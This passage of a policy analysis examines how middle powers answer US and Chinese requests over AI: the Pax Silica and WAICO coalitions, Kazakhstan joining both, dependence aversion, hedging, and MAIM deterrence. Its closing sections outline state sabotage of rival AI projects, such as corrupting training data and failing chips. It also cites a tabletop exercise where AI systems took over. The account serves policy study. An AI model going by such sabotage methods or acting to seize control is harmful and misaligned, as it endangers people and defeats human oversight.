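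At the June summit, 35 governments also signed what Washington calls the AI Opportunity Statement. The text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, favours light regulation, joint research and private investment. The signatories "plan", "seek" and "aspire" but take on no firm duties. The statement does not mention China, membership of other bodies or slowing the development of dangerous systems. A government could sign because it wanted faster AI development at home, regardless of its views on China's AI.

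China launched WAICO, its own AI organisation, in Shanghai in July, offering members mainly technology and a say in the rules. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China will provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries over five years. Beijing also promotes Chinese models that anyone can download. Stanciuc traces the organisation's principles to a paper that China submitted to the United Nations in July, which states that countries have a right to choose their own path in digital technology. That principle appeals to a government under American pressure to choose a side. But Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its best models, which would make its offer less generous.

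WAICO had 38 members by mid-August, but *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, a late-November editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports 37. The members may have been counted differently, but either way, growth seems to have stopped after the first month. The editorial reports 26 signatories for Pax Silica.

### The letter about choosing sides

In a draft letter that Reuters revealed on 14 August, the State Department sought to make membership of the American coalition exclusive. The letter was addressed to all 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, although about ten had never joined Pax Silica. The Reuters report, carried by The Indian Express, quotes an unnamed American official as saying "you can't have it both ways". The threatened penalty was exclusion from the coalition. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*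 that Pax Silica's framework is non-binding and that the letter was meant to close that gap.

No public evidence shows that Washington sent the letter. The draft was undated, and the State Department refused to comment on it. *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), published by Azattyq Asia, the Russian-language Central Asian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, still described the letter as unsent on 7 September. It also cites a report that Paul Kapur, an assistant secretary of state, visited Kazakhstan in late August and raised concerns about the country's membership of two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. If that report is correct, Washington delivered the message in person to the government it most concerned. Kazakhstan's reply is not known.

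The coalition's next document, the San Francisco Declaration, did not contain the demand. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) does not mention membership of rival bodies. It calls for cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government to decide what to control, and it sets up working groups on matters such as supply chains and AI security. Ten governments signed it on 15 November, namely the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan did not sign, and neither did the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose companies ASML and TSMC control two of the most important chokepoints. The signing took place at a retreat for founders, so some members may not have been invited.

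Two signatories talked to Beijing about AI within days. According to The Standard, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, spoke of working with China on AI in health care and manufacturing. Neither step breaks a promise in the declaration. A dialogue on safety could even help with restraint, because it lets a state friendly with Washington raise the dangers of AI with Beijing.

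The leak may still have had an effect. RUSI, a London defence institute, found in October that Kazakhstan was the only Pax Silica signatory in WAICO, as in August. Singapore has not announced whether it will accept its invitation. Other governments may have stayed out because they had read about the letter, or may never have planned to join. The United States has not applied its rule consistently, either. Bean reports that the second phase of its port and customs project would include Indonesia, which is outside Pax Silica and helped to found WAICO.

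### Why Kazakhstan joined both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) records that he also signed the AI Opportunity Statement. On 16 July Kazakhstan signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, where President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke the next day at China's main AI conference.

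RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* attributes the decision mainly to Kazakhstan's needs. Oil makes up about half of the country's exports, and the government wants AI to become an export industry. Both national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. A planned $10 billion group of data centres would use 100,000 more Nvidia processors. China supplies other parts of the country's AI infrastructure. WAICO also offers Kazakhstan a say in drafting international rules, which buying chips could not provide.

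Kazakhstan also has something to offer both sides. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of what American civilian reactors received, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). A company there plans to produce gallium, whose supply China dominates. Expelling Kazakhstan would therefore set back one of Pax Silica's aims, finding minerals outside China. Washington's stronger threat would be to refuse licences for the 100,000 processors, but the draft letter did not mention that.

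The double membership also fits Kazakhstan's long-standing policy of keeping good relations with competing powers. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, told Azattyq Asia that joining both was not a mistake, but that Kazakhstan had probably not expected the Americans to object so strongly. He thought American pressure could easily backfire.

Kazakh officials have not commented publicly on the American objection, but their actions suggest that Kazakhstan decided to wait and see whether Washington would enforce its demand. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that on 18 August, four days after the leak, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI research platform together. At the end of the month, Tokayev told China's state news agency that the two countries' approaches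 to AI were in harmony. But in October, a Kazakh telecoms company signed an initial agreement with an American developer to build a data centre.

Uzbekistan, a member of WAICO but not of Pax Silica, was more open. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said on 24 August that American companies had the best chips and models, that Chinese models were much cheaper, and that "we would like to have access to both".

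### What China asks of the same governments

Beijing mostly asks governments to do nothing. In April 2025 its commerce ministry warned countries against making trade deals with Washington at China's expense and promised countermeasures against any that did. The next month, American officials said that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. The ministry then warned that anyone who helped enforce that policy could be breaking Chinese law. A company that sells in both markets could therefore face penalties from one government for obeying the other.

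China has made more specific threats in private. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe retaliation if it further tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. In 2025 a South Korean newspaper reported that Beijing had told Korean companies not to send goods containing Chinese rare earths to American arms makers. The effect of such warnings is hard to judge from outside, because if Japan leaves its controls unchanged, the threat may have worked, or Japan may never have meant to tighten them.

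China's mineral controls make these warnings somewhat more credible. China announced its licensing rule for gallium and germanium in July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rule on DUV machines. In December 2024, a day after new American chip controls, it banned exports of both metals to the United States and forbade buyers in other countries to pass them on there. A broader rule announced in October 2025 would have required case-by-case approval for rare earths used to make advanced chips, or for AI research with military potential, even when the buyer was in a third country. China suspended both the ban and the broader rule in November 2025. The Standard cites International Energy Agency figures that rank China as the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, so China could impose such controls again on many materials.

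Asking a state to do nothing has practical advantages, because its government can comply without passing a law, announcing a policy or explaining itself to voters, and it keeps its trade with China. Washington, by contrast, has to persuade governments to act, and everyone can see when they refuse.

### Selling chips while asking others to stop

The United States weakened its own case when it relaxed its export controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. This revenue share makes it harder for Washington to answer European lawmakers' complaint of double standards.

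American officials can partly justify selling chips to China while asking the Netherlands and Japan to withhold lithography machines. A chip wears out or becomes outdated within several years, whereas a lithography machine lets China produce chips for much longer. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in 2025 that selling Chinese developers enough American chips would keep them reliant on American technology. On this view, selling chips and withholding machines both keep China dependent. The argument is coherent, but under this policy American companies get the profits while Dutch and Japanese ones bear much of the cost. The policy also does nothing to reduce the compute available to a Chinese project in the next few years, which would matter most if AGI were close.

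The reversals also raise doubt about whether American controls will last. As part of the truce of November 2025, Washington suspended a rule that had extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. An ally that adopts a control at Washington's request has no guarantee that Washington won't later trade away its own version. The Commerce Department tightened controls in November 2026 with new limits on overseas data centres, but a single tightening doesn't erase the earlier reversals.

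Even American companies have been tempted to buy from the industry Washington wants to contain, so Washington has some of the same trouble with its own companies that Seoul and The Hague have with theirs. In August, Apple was testing memory chips from two Chinese makers because of a global shortage. Qi and Yin cite an interview in which Lutnick said the administration did not want Apple to buy them.

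### How the answers compare

| Government | Main request | Pressure or reward | Answer | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Withhold EUV machines (2018), then advanced DUV machines (2022) | Possible loss of American parts, later an exemption from American rules | Let the EUV licence lapse in 2019, licensed DUV exports from 2023, opposes the MATCH Act | Military misuse and Dutch technological leadership |
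| Japan | Match American equipment controls (2022) | The same exemption | Controlled 23 types of equipment from 2023, resisted more in 2024 | International peace |
| South Korea | Not to replace Micron's sales (2023), then to control equipment (2024) | Permits for Korean factories in China | Left sales to its companies, slow to adopt controls | Companies decide for themselves |
| Taiwan | Stop supplying Huawei (2020) and other Chinese AI chip designers (2024) | Possible loss of American machines | TSMC complied, the government added its own list in 2025 | Weapons proliferation and national security |
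| United Arab Emirates | Cut G42's ties to Chinese suppliers (2023) | American chips and investment | G42 agreed within months | G42 could not work with both sides |
| Kazakhstan | Choose between the two coalitions (2026) | Exclusion from Pax Silica | Stayed in both | None given |

Taiwan and G42 came closest to full compliance, the Netherlands and Japan complied in part, South Korea delayed, and Kazakhstan hedged. None of them publicly refused outright. Partial compliance usually meant restricting the newest goods while protecting older business, much as sellers of nuclear plants had done. The suppliers also wrote their rules in general terms or cited concerns about weapons, which gave Beijing less of an excuse to retaliate.

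American legal power lay behind most of the compliance. TSMC could not have kept supplying Huawei without risking its access to American machines, and G42 could not have bought Nvidia's chips without licences. The clearest exception is the EUV machine, which American rules did not cover in 2018, although Washington could still have withheld parts. So these cases are better evidence of what governments do under pressure than of what they would do if merely asked. The record is probably also missing refusals, because neither government has much reason to publicise a private request that failed.

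No government in the table said it was acting because China might lose control of a powerful AI system. Washington mostly asked for help against China's military and its technology companies, and the replies dealt with the same concerns. No one has tested whether a warning about superintelligence would persuade the Dutch or the Koreans to do more than a warning about weapons has.

### Public reasons and private ones

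Governments have good reasons to misstate their motives. An ally that says it acted for its own security looks independent at home and gives Beijing less reason to retaliate. One that leaves the decision to its companies avoids offending Washington or Beijing. Ministers can also present a favour to a national manufacturer as a matter of principle.

The case of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and other products, shows how far the public explanation can differ from the record. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at the Chinese-owned company, citing serious management failings. Court documents soon showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape American restrictions. The Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure. This may be true,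 since the government also had evidence that the chief executive was moving technology and money out of Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, car makers ran short of chips, and the Netherlands suspended its order in November.

A government's actions when a request changes are usually better evidence of its motives than its statements. For example, the Dutch minister cited security for the 2024 licence rule, but the rule covered machines whose export Washington had already claimed control over. That timing suggests that the Dutch wanted their own say over ASML's exports, though it cannot show whether they would have wanted it as much if the claim had come from anyone else.

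## Whether states resist depending on a single patron

The Dutch government may have acted out of dependence aversion when it took over some of ASML's export licensing from Washington in 2024. Dependence aversion is a willingness to give something up to avoid relying on one patron, apart from any other reason to refuse that patron. Anyone asking for a government's help needs to know whether it has this motive. Enough money should persuade a state that refuses because it would lose sales, but payment in American chips may make a state more reluctant if it refuses because it dislikes relying on Washington.

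### How trade becomes power

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which drew on Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours. Trade makes a state stronger by supplying goods it needs, which Hirschman called the supply effect. It also gives the state power over its partners because it can threaten to stop trading, which he called the influence effect. The threat is stronger the more a partner gains from the trade and the harder that trade is to replace. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Germany also paid its neighbours more than the world price for their exports, which gave them less reason to look for other customers. Hirschman accepted that overpaying could buy influence but denied that it was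 necessary.

Hirschman later thought he had made dependence look too permanent. In *Beyond asymmetry*, an essay criticising his younger self, he argued that the imbalance can undo itself because the relationship matters far more to the weaker country. Its government therefore pays closer attention, and may work harder to escape dependence than the stronger country's government works to maintain it.

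Hirschman mostly considered pairs of countries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) considers networks in which a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

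The state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies involved. With European agreement, the United States could monitor and cut off users of SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange payments. It could spy on much of the world's internet traffic without anyone's agreement, but it had no comparable way to make American internet companies shut other countries out. The European Union had potential leverage over SWIFT, but its financial regulation was so fragmented that it could use that leverage only when all its members agreed. American export rules give Washington the legal reach over chips that it lacked over the internet.

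Farrell and Newman argue that Europe accepted American financial sanctions in the past because it gained more from the networks than it suffered from American control, and that a state leaves only when the disadvantages of staying exceed the benefits. Their explanation does not rely on how Europeans feel about dependence. When Washington reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the French finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet", and European officials began exploring payment channels outside its reach. On this account, a government that tolerates dependence for decades can turn against it after one damaging surprise.

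### What a weaker state loses when the rival project fails

Helping one great power defeat the other's AI project can remove the alternative that gives a weaker state its bargaining power. Suppose access to frontier AI is worth 100 to the weaker state and costs the patron 20 to provide, so a deal creates 80 for them to share. If the state could buy from the rival instead and come out 50 ahead, it will only accept a deal with the patron that leaves it at least 50 ahead. If the two split the remaining 30 evenly, the state gets 65 and the patron 15. If the rival's project fails and nobody else sells frontier AI, they split the whole 80 and get 40 each. The weaker state loses 25, even though it never bought anything from the rival.

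A government should weigh that loss by how much its help raises the chance that the rival fails. The key supplier in the earlier example lowers the project's chance of success by 20 percentage points, so its expected loss is 5. A state that lowers the chance by one point expects to lose only 0.25. But a state that agrees to cut its own ties with the rival loses the alternative at once and is 25 worse off even if the project succeeds. Most states should therefore resist a demand to choose a bloc more strongly than a request to withhold goods.

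This argument assumes that both projects could survive and compete for customers. If the first state to build superintelligence would dominate everyone else, the rival's success would only replace one patron with another.

Even a government without any dependence aversion would have an ordinary interest in keeping its bargaining power. In the example, such a government would give up the alternative for a guaranteed payment of 26. A government that refused this payment, with no other reason to do so, would be showing dependence aversion.

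### Hedging

Many states respond to great-power rivalry by hedging, keeping useful ties with both sides to limit the damage if either turns hostile or unreliable. *Getting hedging right* (Kuik, 2021) compares this to insurance. When the stakes and the uncertainty are both high, a state avoids taking sides and pursues opposite measures towards the two powers so that it has a fallback. *Theorizing Hedging* (Kuik, 2026) finds that hedging is the most common behaviour of states that are not great powers. International conditions largely explain when these states start or stop hedging, while domestic politics explains why they hedge in different ways.

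*Better safe than sorry* (Simón and Figiaconi, 2024) defines hedging more narrowly, as having equally close security ties with both powers or none with either. A hedging state sees the rising power as a possible but not imminent danger, doubts that the established power can contain it, and fears punishment for backing the loser. The Netherlands behaved this way before the First World War. Dutch politicians preparing for war in 1914 failed to tell their own military whether it would fight Germany or Britain.

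Some scholars think hedging gets harder as great powers compete more fiercely. Simón and Figiaconi argue that it may get easier for states valuable enough to tip a war, because each great power would rather reassure such a state than risk pushing it towards the other. Britain and Germany took this approach with the Netherlands, and the United States and China do so with Singapore.

The pattern only partly holds in AI. Washington has so far tolerated Singapore's talks with WAICO and Kazakhstan's membership of both coalitions, yet it is pressing the Netherlands, which controls a more important chokepoint than either. The Netherlands is a NATO member and very unlikely to side with China, so Washington risks less by pressing it. A state's value may therefore protect it from pressure only if it could plausibly change sides.

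A government can keep a second supplier simply to limit its losses if it is cut off from the first, so hedging doesn't prove that it dislikes dependence itself. A government that did would probably pay more for the second supplier than that protection alone would justify.

### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* examines the opposite choice, in which a middle power ties its future to one superpower. It assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI and that AI systems come to do most AI research. The country whose AI systems were best at research would then improve them fastest, and its lead would grow. A country that had fallen behind and expected to lose might attack while it still could.

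Middle powers could do little to stop such a race. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a programme by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Nuclear-armed middle powers could threaten to use their weapons, but it would be hard to specify which step in AI development would trigger an attack, and they could not carry out the threat gradually.

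The remaining strategy is the "Vassal's Wager" described earlier. For the wager to succeed, the patron must win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's sovereignty. The ally would have no recourse if the patron did not respect it. If this last condition, like the others, has a 70 per cent chance of being met, the wager's odds of success fall from about a third to about 24 per cent.

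That figure is less damning than it looks, because war and loss of control would ruin neutral states too. Suppose the winner would respect its own allies' sovereignty with probability 0.7, neutral states' with probability 0.5, and its rival's allies' with probability 0.2. If the choice of side doesn't change the risk of war or lost control, joining a patron is better than staying neutral only when the patron has more than a 60 per cent chance of winning. A government unsure who was ahead should stay neutral, while one confident of an American victory might reasonably align with Washington.

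Refusing Washington's requests would not restore a middle power's independence in this scenario, because the country would face a dominant superpower whichever side won. A government that feared subordination above all would want to hold both superpowers' projects back, perhaps through a treaty among middle powers. If AI progress levels off before either side wins, several suppliers could survive, and middle powers could still benefit from competition between them. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that middle powers could lose diplomatic leverage even then, as companies based in the superpowers automated the middle powers' economies.

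### Telling dependence aversion from other motives

A government that resists a request may have several reasons at once, but different changes should overcome each one.

| Reason for refusing | What should change the answer | What a dependence-averse government would do |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Full compensation | Reject compensation that ties it more closely to the patron |
| Doubt about the danger | Good evidence that the danger is real | Accept the evidence but prefer limits on both great powers |
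| Fear of retaliation | Protection, or a way to help secretly | Remain reluctant even if its help stayed secret |
| Free-riding | Proof that its own help is decisive | Become more reluctant, since its help could leave only one patron |
| Weaker bargaining position | Reliable guarantees of future price and supply | Still pay to keep a second supplier |

A government that wants to avoid depending on a single patron should also respond in much the same way when the great powers swap roles. If it would help Beijing restrain an American project on the same terms it refused when Washington sought help restraining a Chinese one, it probably objects to the United States in particular.

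The known answers clearly pass few of these tests. Lost sales and fear of Chinese retaliation could explain most of the reluctance in Japan and South Korea, and much of the Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act. Doubt about the danger could have contributed everywhere, because Washington hardly ever based its requests on the risk of losing control of AI. Free-riding fits the Dutch case poorly, because the Netherlands let the licence lapse in 2019 even though it knew that only ASML could supply an EUV machine. Aversion to dependence fits that decision no better, since it predicts that states will be most reluctant where their help matters most.

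The Dutch licence rule of 2024 is better evidence of a wish for autonomy. ASML expected no financial effect, so lost sales can't explain the rule, and a government that mainly feared China could have let Washington take the blame. But the Dutch gave up almost nothing by adopting the rule, so it is weak evidence of how much they would give up for autonomy. Their trade minister had also named unwanted long-term dependencies as a reason for the 2023 controls. If she meant dependence on China, the same motive could lead a government to accept an American request.

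Kazakhstan had no advanced chip sales to protect when it joined both coalitions, and joining put American licences for its data centres at risk. But each coalition offered something it wanted. Uzbekistan's presidential aide gave similarly practical reasons, quality and price, for wanting access to both countries' technology. A buyer can have those reasons without disliking dependence.

France is a possible exception. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), France initially opposed the European Union's membership of Pax Silica, although joining a non-binding coalition would not by itself have cost French exporters anything. France also has a national AI company, Mistral, to promote, so its opposition may have been partly commercial.

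The clearest evidence against the view that states strongly resist depending on a single patron comes from the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati AI company G42 gave up its Chinese hardware and investments to get American chips, choosing to rely more on the United States. The country still hedged somewhat, since its telecoms company e& continued to work with Huawei.

An American order in June 2026 offers a rough natural experiment. According to Brookings, the order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The order gave every foreign customer a new reason to fear dependence on the United States but didn't change what they would lose in sales to China. The European Union still joined Pax Silica in late June, and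 ten more countries signed that month. Those governments had probably decided before the order, so their signatures are only weak evidence that the fear was small. Their next renewals and purchases would be better evidence.

### Fear of dependence and dependence itself

Fear of future dependence encourages a government to refuse a patron's request, but existing dependence can force it to agree. In the inequality used earlier, future dependence increases the harm from added reliance, and existing dependence increases the penalty for refusing.

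The key supplier in that example expected a benefit of 20 from helping and a cost of 25, so it refused. Suppose it already gets services worth 60 from the requesting state and thinks refusal would bring a 20 per cent chance of losing them. Avoiding that risk is worth 12, which raises the benefit of agreeing to 32, so the supplier agrees. If a stronger dislike of dependence then raised the cost of added reliance from 5 to 10, the total cost would be 30 and the supplier would still agree. An outside observer could not tell from its agreement whether it was a willing ally or a resentful one.

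Taiwan's compliance is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't mind depending on the United States. What governments do after giving in may be better evidence. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) notes that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Seoul supported domestic producers to reduce its reliance on Japan. Farrell and Newman describe a similar response in China after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE. Both governments spent money to become less dependent, but both had just seen a supplier use their dependence against them, so a government with no special dislike of dependence might have done the same.

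Two role-plays in the AI Futures series of tabletop exercises, which simulate the run-up to superintelligence, show how players expected existing dependence to affect states' choices. In the first, a competent American government, deeply worried about AI, led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

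In the second game, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected the real companies and governments to act. China had less compute and international influence than its rival, and little to offer a leading country that didn't care about the risk of AI taking over. The AIs won easily. The difference between the two games suggests that it matters a great deal which state makes the request. Unlike Beijing, Washington could offer its rival a share of the future that the rival would otherwise probably lose.

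A single role-play can't show what Brazil would do. The players supplied Brazil's fear of the United States, so the game reflects their beliefs about Brazil's government. "Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. Another participant thought China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more boldly. Kuik cites a 2022 article by Hussein Kalout and Feliciano de Sá Guimarães that instead describes the real Brazil as hedging between the United States and China to protect itself.

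### What the surveys measure

Two surveys published in 2026 asked people in several countries about AI and international politics, though neither asked about dependence. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the choice. The proposals favoured either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally.

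Respondents chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other features. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation to national regulation. Those in China preferred national regulation, and those in the United States had no clear preference.

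The publics that wanted international rules were those outside the two leading AI powers. This is equally consistent with a wish not to leave AI to Washington and Beijing and with a belief that a global technology needs global rules. Respondents weren't told which country would lead the international effort or whether it would restrain anyone's AI project, so someone who chose "international" might have welcomed or opposed an American-led coalition.

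For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States in January 2026. They asked about six military uses of AI, ranging from advice on non-lethal tasks to machines that kill without human approval. The latter was the least popular use in every country. People who saw AI as beneficial were the most supportive of military AI overall. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country needed it for protection, which would be an example of the security dilemma in public opinion.

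The survey also found more support for military AI among people in Britain who trusted the United States and people in Europe who distrusted Russia. These are correlations, and supporting an army's use of AI is different from agreeing to rely on a foreign supplier for it.

A conjoint experiment could test dependence aversion directly. It could describe a request to restrict chip exports and vary which great power makes it, whether it comes with full compensation, and whether a second supplier of AI would remain. If respondents rejected fully compensated requests much more often when only one supplier would remain, whichever great power was asking, that would be good evidence that voters are averse to dependence. It would not show whether ministers are too.

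### Alignment with one great power

Chatham House considers deliberate alignment the most coherent choice for many middle powers. An aligned state commits to American or Chinese technology in return for access, security and lower costs, and avoids the expense of developing its own or managing several suppliers. Chatham House recommends "informed dependence", in which the state writes its rights to access into an agreement, specifies when the patron may suspend them, and keeps enough experts at home to judge the systems and prepare a way out.

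The case against alignment is that the weaker state can rarely enforce such an agreement. Chatham House itself calls alignment a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. Gupta (2026) warns in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that a patron could also harm an ally without cutting off access, by slowing a service or quietly replacing the best model with an older one. In a military operation, even a small delay could be disastrous, and the ally might be unable to prove that it was deliberate.

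Hedging between suppliers avoids some of this risk. According to Chatham House, Japan uses Nvidia chips and American cloud services while paying for Japanese-language models for its government. But making systems from different countries work together takes a lot of expertise, and buying from every supplier can make them all suspicious. Chatham House recommends hedging mainly for technically skilled states that face no immediate threat to their existence.

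### Preserved choice

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea jointly build enough AI capacity to keep a choice of suppliers, without trying to match the superpowers. They would share the cost of computing, large training runs and testing, and each country would build its own applications on top. The proposal focuses on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Governments would commit to buying from one another's companies so that the new products would have customers.

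Japan's Noetra project is a promising start, with 44 investors and plans for models that run robots and industrial equipment. But this approach is still far from independence, because the project's computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. It also faces a strong competitor in China, which installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

Money is the most obvious weakness. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programmes could plausibly provide tens of billions. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. The European Union's tender for large AI data centres offers at most €10 billion of public money, and its members still compete over where to put them.

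Washington might also try to stop the project, so a strategy meant to keep choices open and reduce pressure could provoke more of it. The United States could attach conditions to chip licences or cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors, or use its security ties to discourage governments from joining. The draft American letter about choosing sides objected to "duplicative initiatives" without naming China, so it could apply to cooperation among America's own allies.

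Liu favours smaller coalitions built around products that no member makes alone, such as the optical components for advanced AI chips, which involve French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies. Each member would have some leverage over the others. Such coalitions need less money, but American law could still apply to any that include an American company.

### Imported frontier AI

Leicht argues that middle powers need the best AI, can't build it and should negotiate to import it. Companies with weaker systems would lose to foreign competitors, and a country with weaker AI than its attackers would struggle to defend its networks. A government could host data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access to their models for itself and its businesses. Leicht prefers the United States to China as a partner and has co-written a proposal for an American programme to export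 AI to allies.

Leicht distinguishes three risks, which need different remedies. An exporter could raise prices, so an importer should design its systems to work with models from several developers. The exporter could ration supply if computing power became scarce, so the importer should draw on data centres in several places and perhaps build some of its own. The exporter could also cut the importer off entirely. Leicht accepts that nobody can eliminate this risk at a reasonable price. He recommends secure national computing for the most sensitive tasks and a weaker model from a close ally as a fallback.

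The main objection is that a state accepts the most serious risk in exchange for better protection from milder ones. Several American developers can compete on price, but one order from Washington could stop them all. Leicht also notes that a British-American technology agreement he considered a good model has stalled. Forethought, a research organisation, agrees that middle powers should not build their own frontier AI but wants them to keep other sources of leverage. It recommends investing in factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, which powerful AI would need, and says nuclear-armed states should keep their ability to retaliate.

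### National self-sufficiency

Some governments want to build as much of the technology as they can at home. Their strongest argument is that only a domestic system would keep working if a foreign supplier cut them off. Few could come close to building one. India's national programme had installed more than 38,000 AI processors by June 2026, all of them foreign. According to Gupta, 90 per cent of the country's AI computing ran on American servers. India signed the Pax Silica declaration in February at the same summit where its prime minister had presented a plan for AI sovereignty. South Korea has committed $75 billion to sovereign AI, but its national models run on Nvidia chips.

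Leicht thinks a half-successful national champion can be worse than none. A government that has spent hundreds of millions on one will be slow to admit failure and may delay buying access elsewhere. It may also make its own offices and companies use inferior products. He would support such developers only if they survived without protection from imports.

Spending on these programmes is the closest public measure of what governments will pay to avoid dependence, but it also covers other goals. South Korea's $75 billion also buys jobs, research and a chance to export, which a government might want even if it trusted its suppliers completely. Isolating the aversion to dependence would require knowing how much extra a government paid for a domestic system that was no better than an imported one and brought no other benefit, and no government publishes that figure.

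## Threats, assurances and agreements that change the answer

Besides paying or punishing the states it asks for help, a great power can change what they and its rival have to fear. It could threaten to disable any AI project that looked like a bid for dominance, promise not to abuse a victory, or accept limits on its own AI as well as its rival's. These steps mainly concern the rival, but each gives third states new reasons to help or stay away.

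### The threat to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after being attacked. It argues that rivals would rather disable a superintelligence project than wait, because its makers could dictate terms to other states if they kept control of it and would put everyone at risk if they lost control.

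The attacks could start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants would come next, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

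*Superintelligence Strategy* presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) both as a description of the world today and as something governments should keep stable. It proposes that governments spell out the steps of escalation in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals could spare ordinary AI services from sabotage. The proposal is modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

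### Detection, thresholds and escalation

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the MAIM prediction into three claims. The claims are that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, that it would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives them probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the ones before it, so the chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that MAIM can seem likely at every step and still be unlikely overall.

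In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat to attack a rival's AI facilities is credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's soil without nuclear weapons, that intelligence would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. One reply collected by Delaney is that compute is concentrated in a few places and is fairly easy to sabotage. Another is that a vague threshold can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. Small attacks could also show where the limits were before anyone launched a large one. But the leading state can add chips gradually, so that no single addition seems worth a war.

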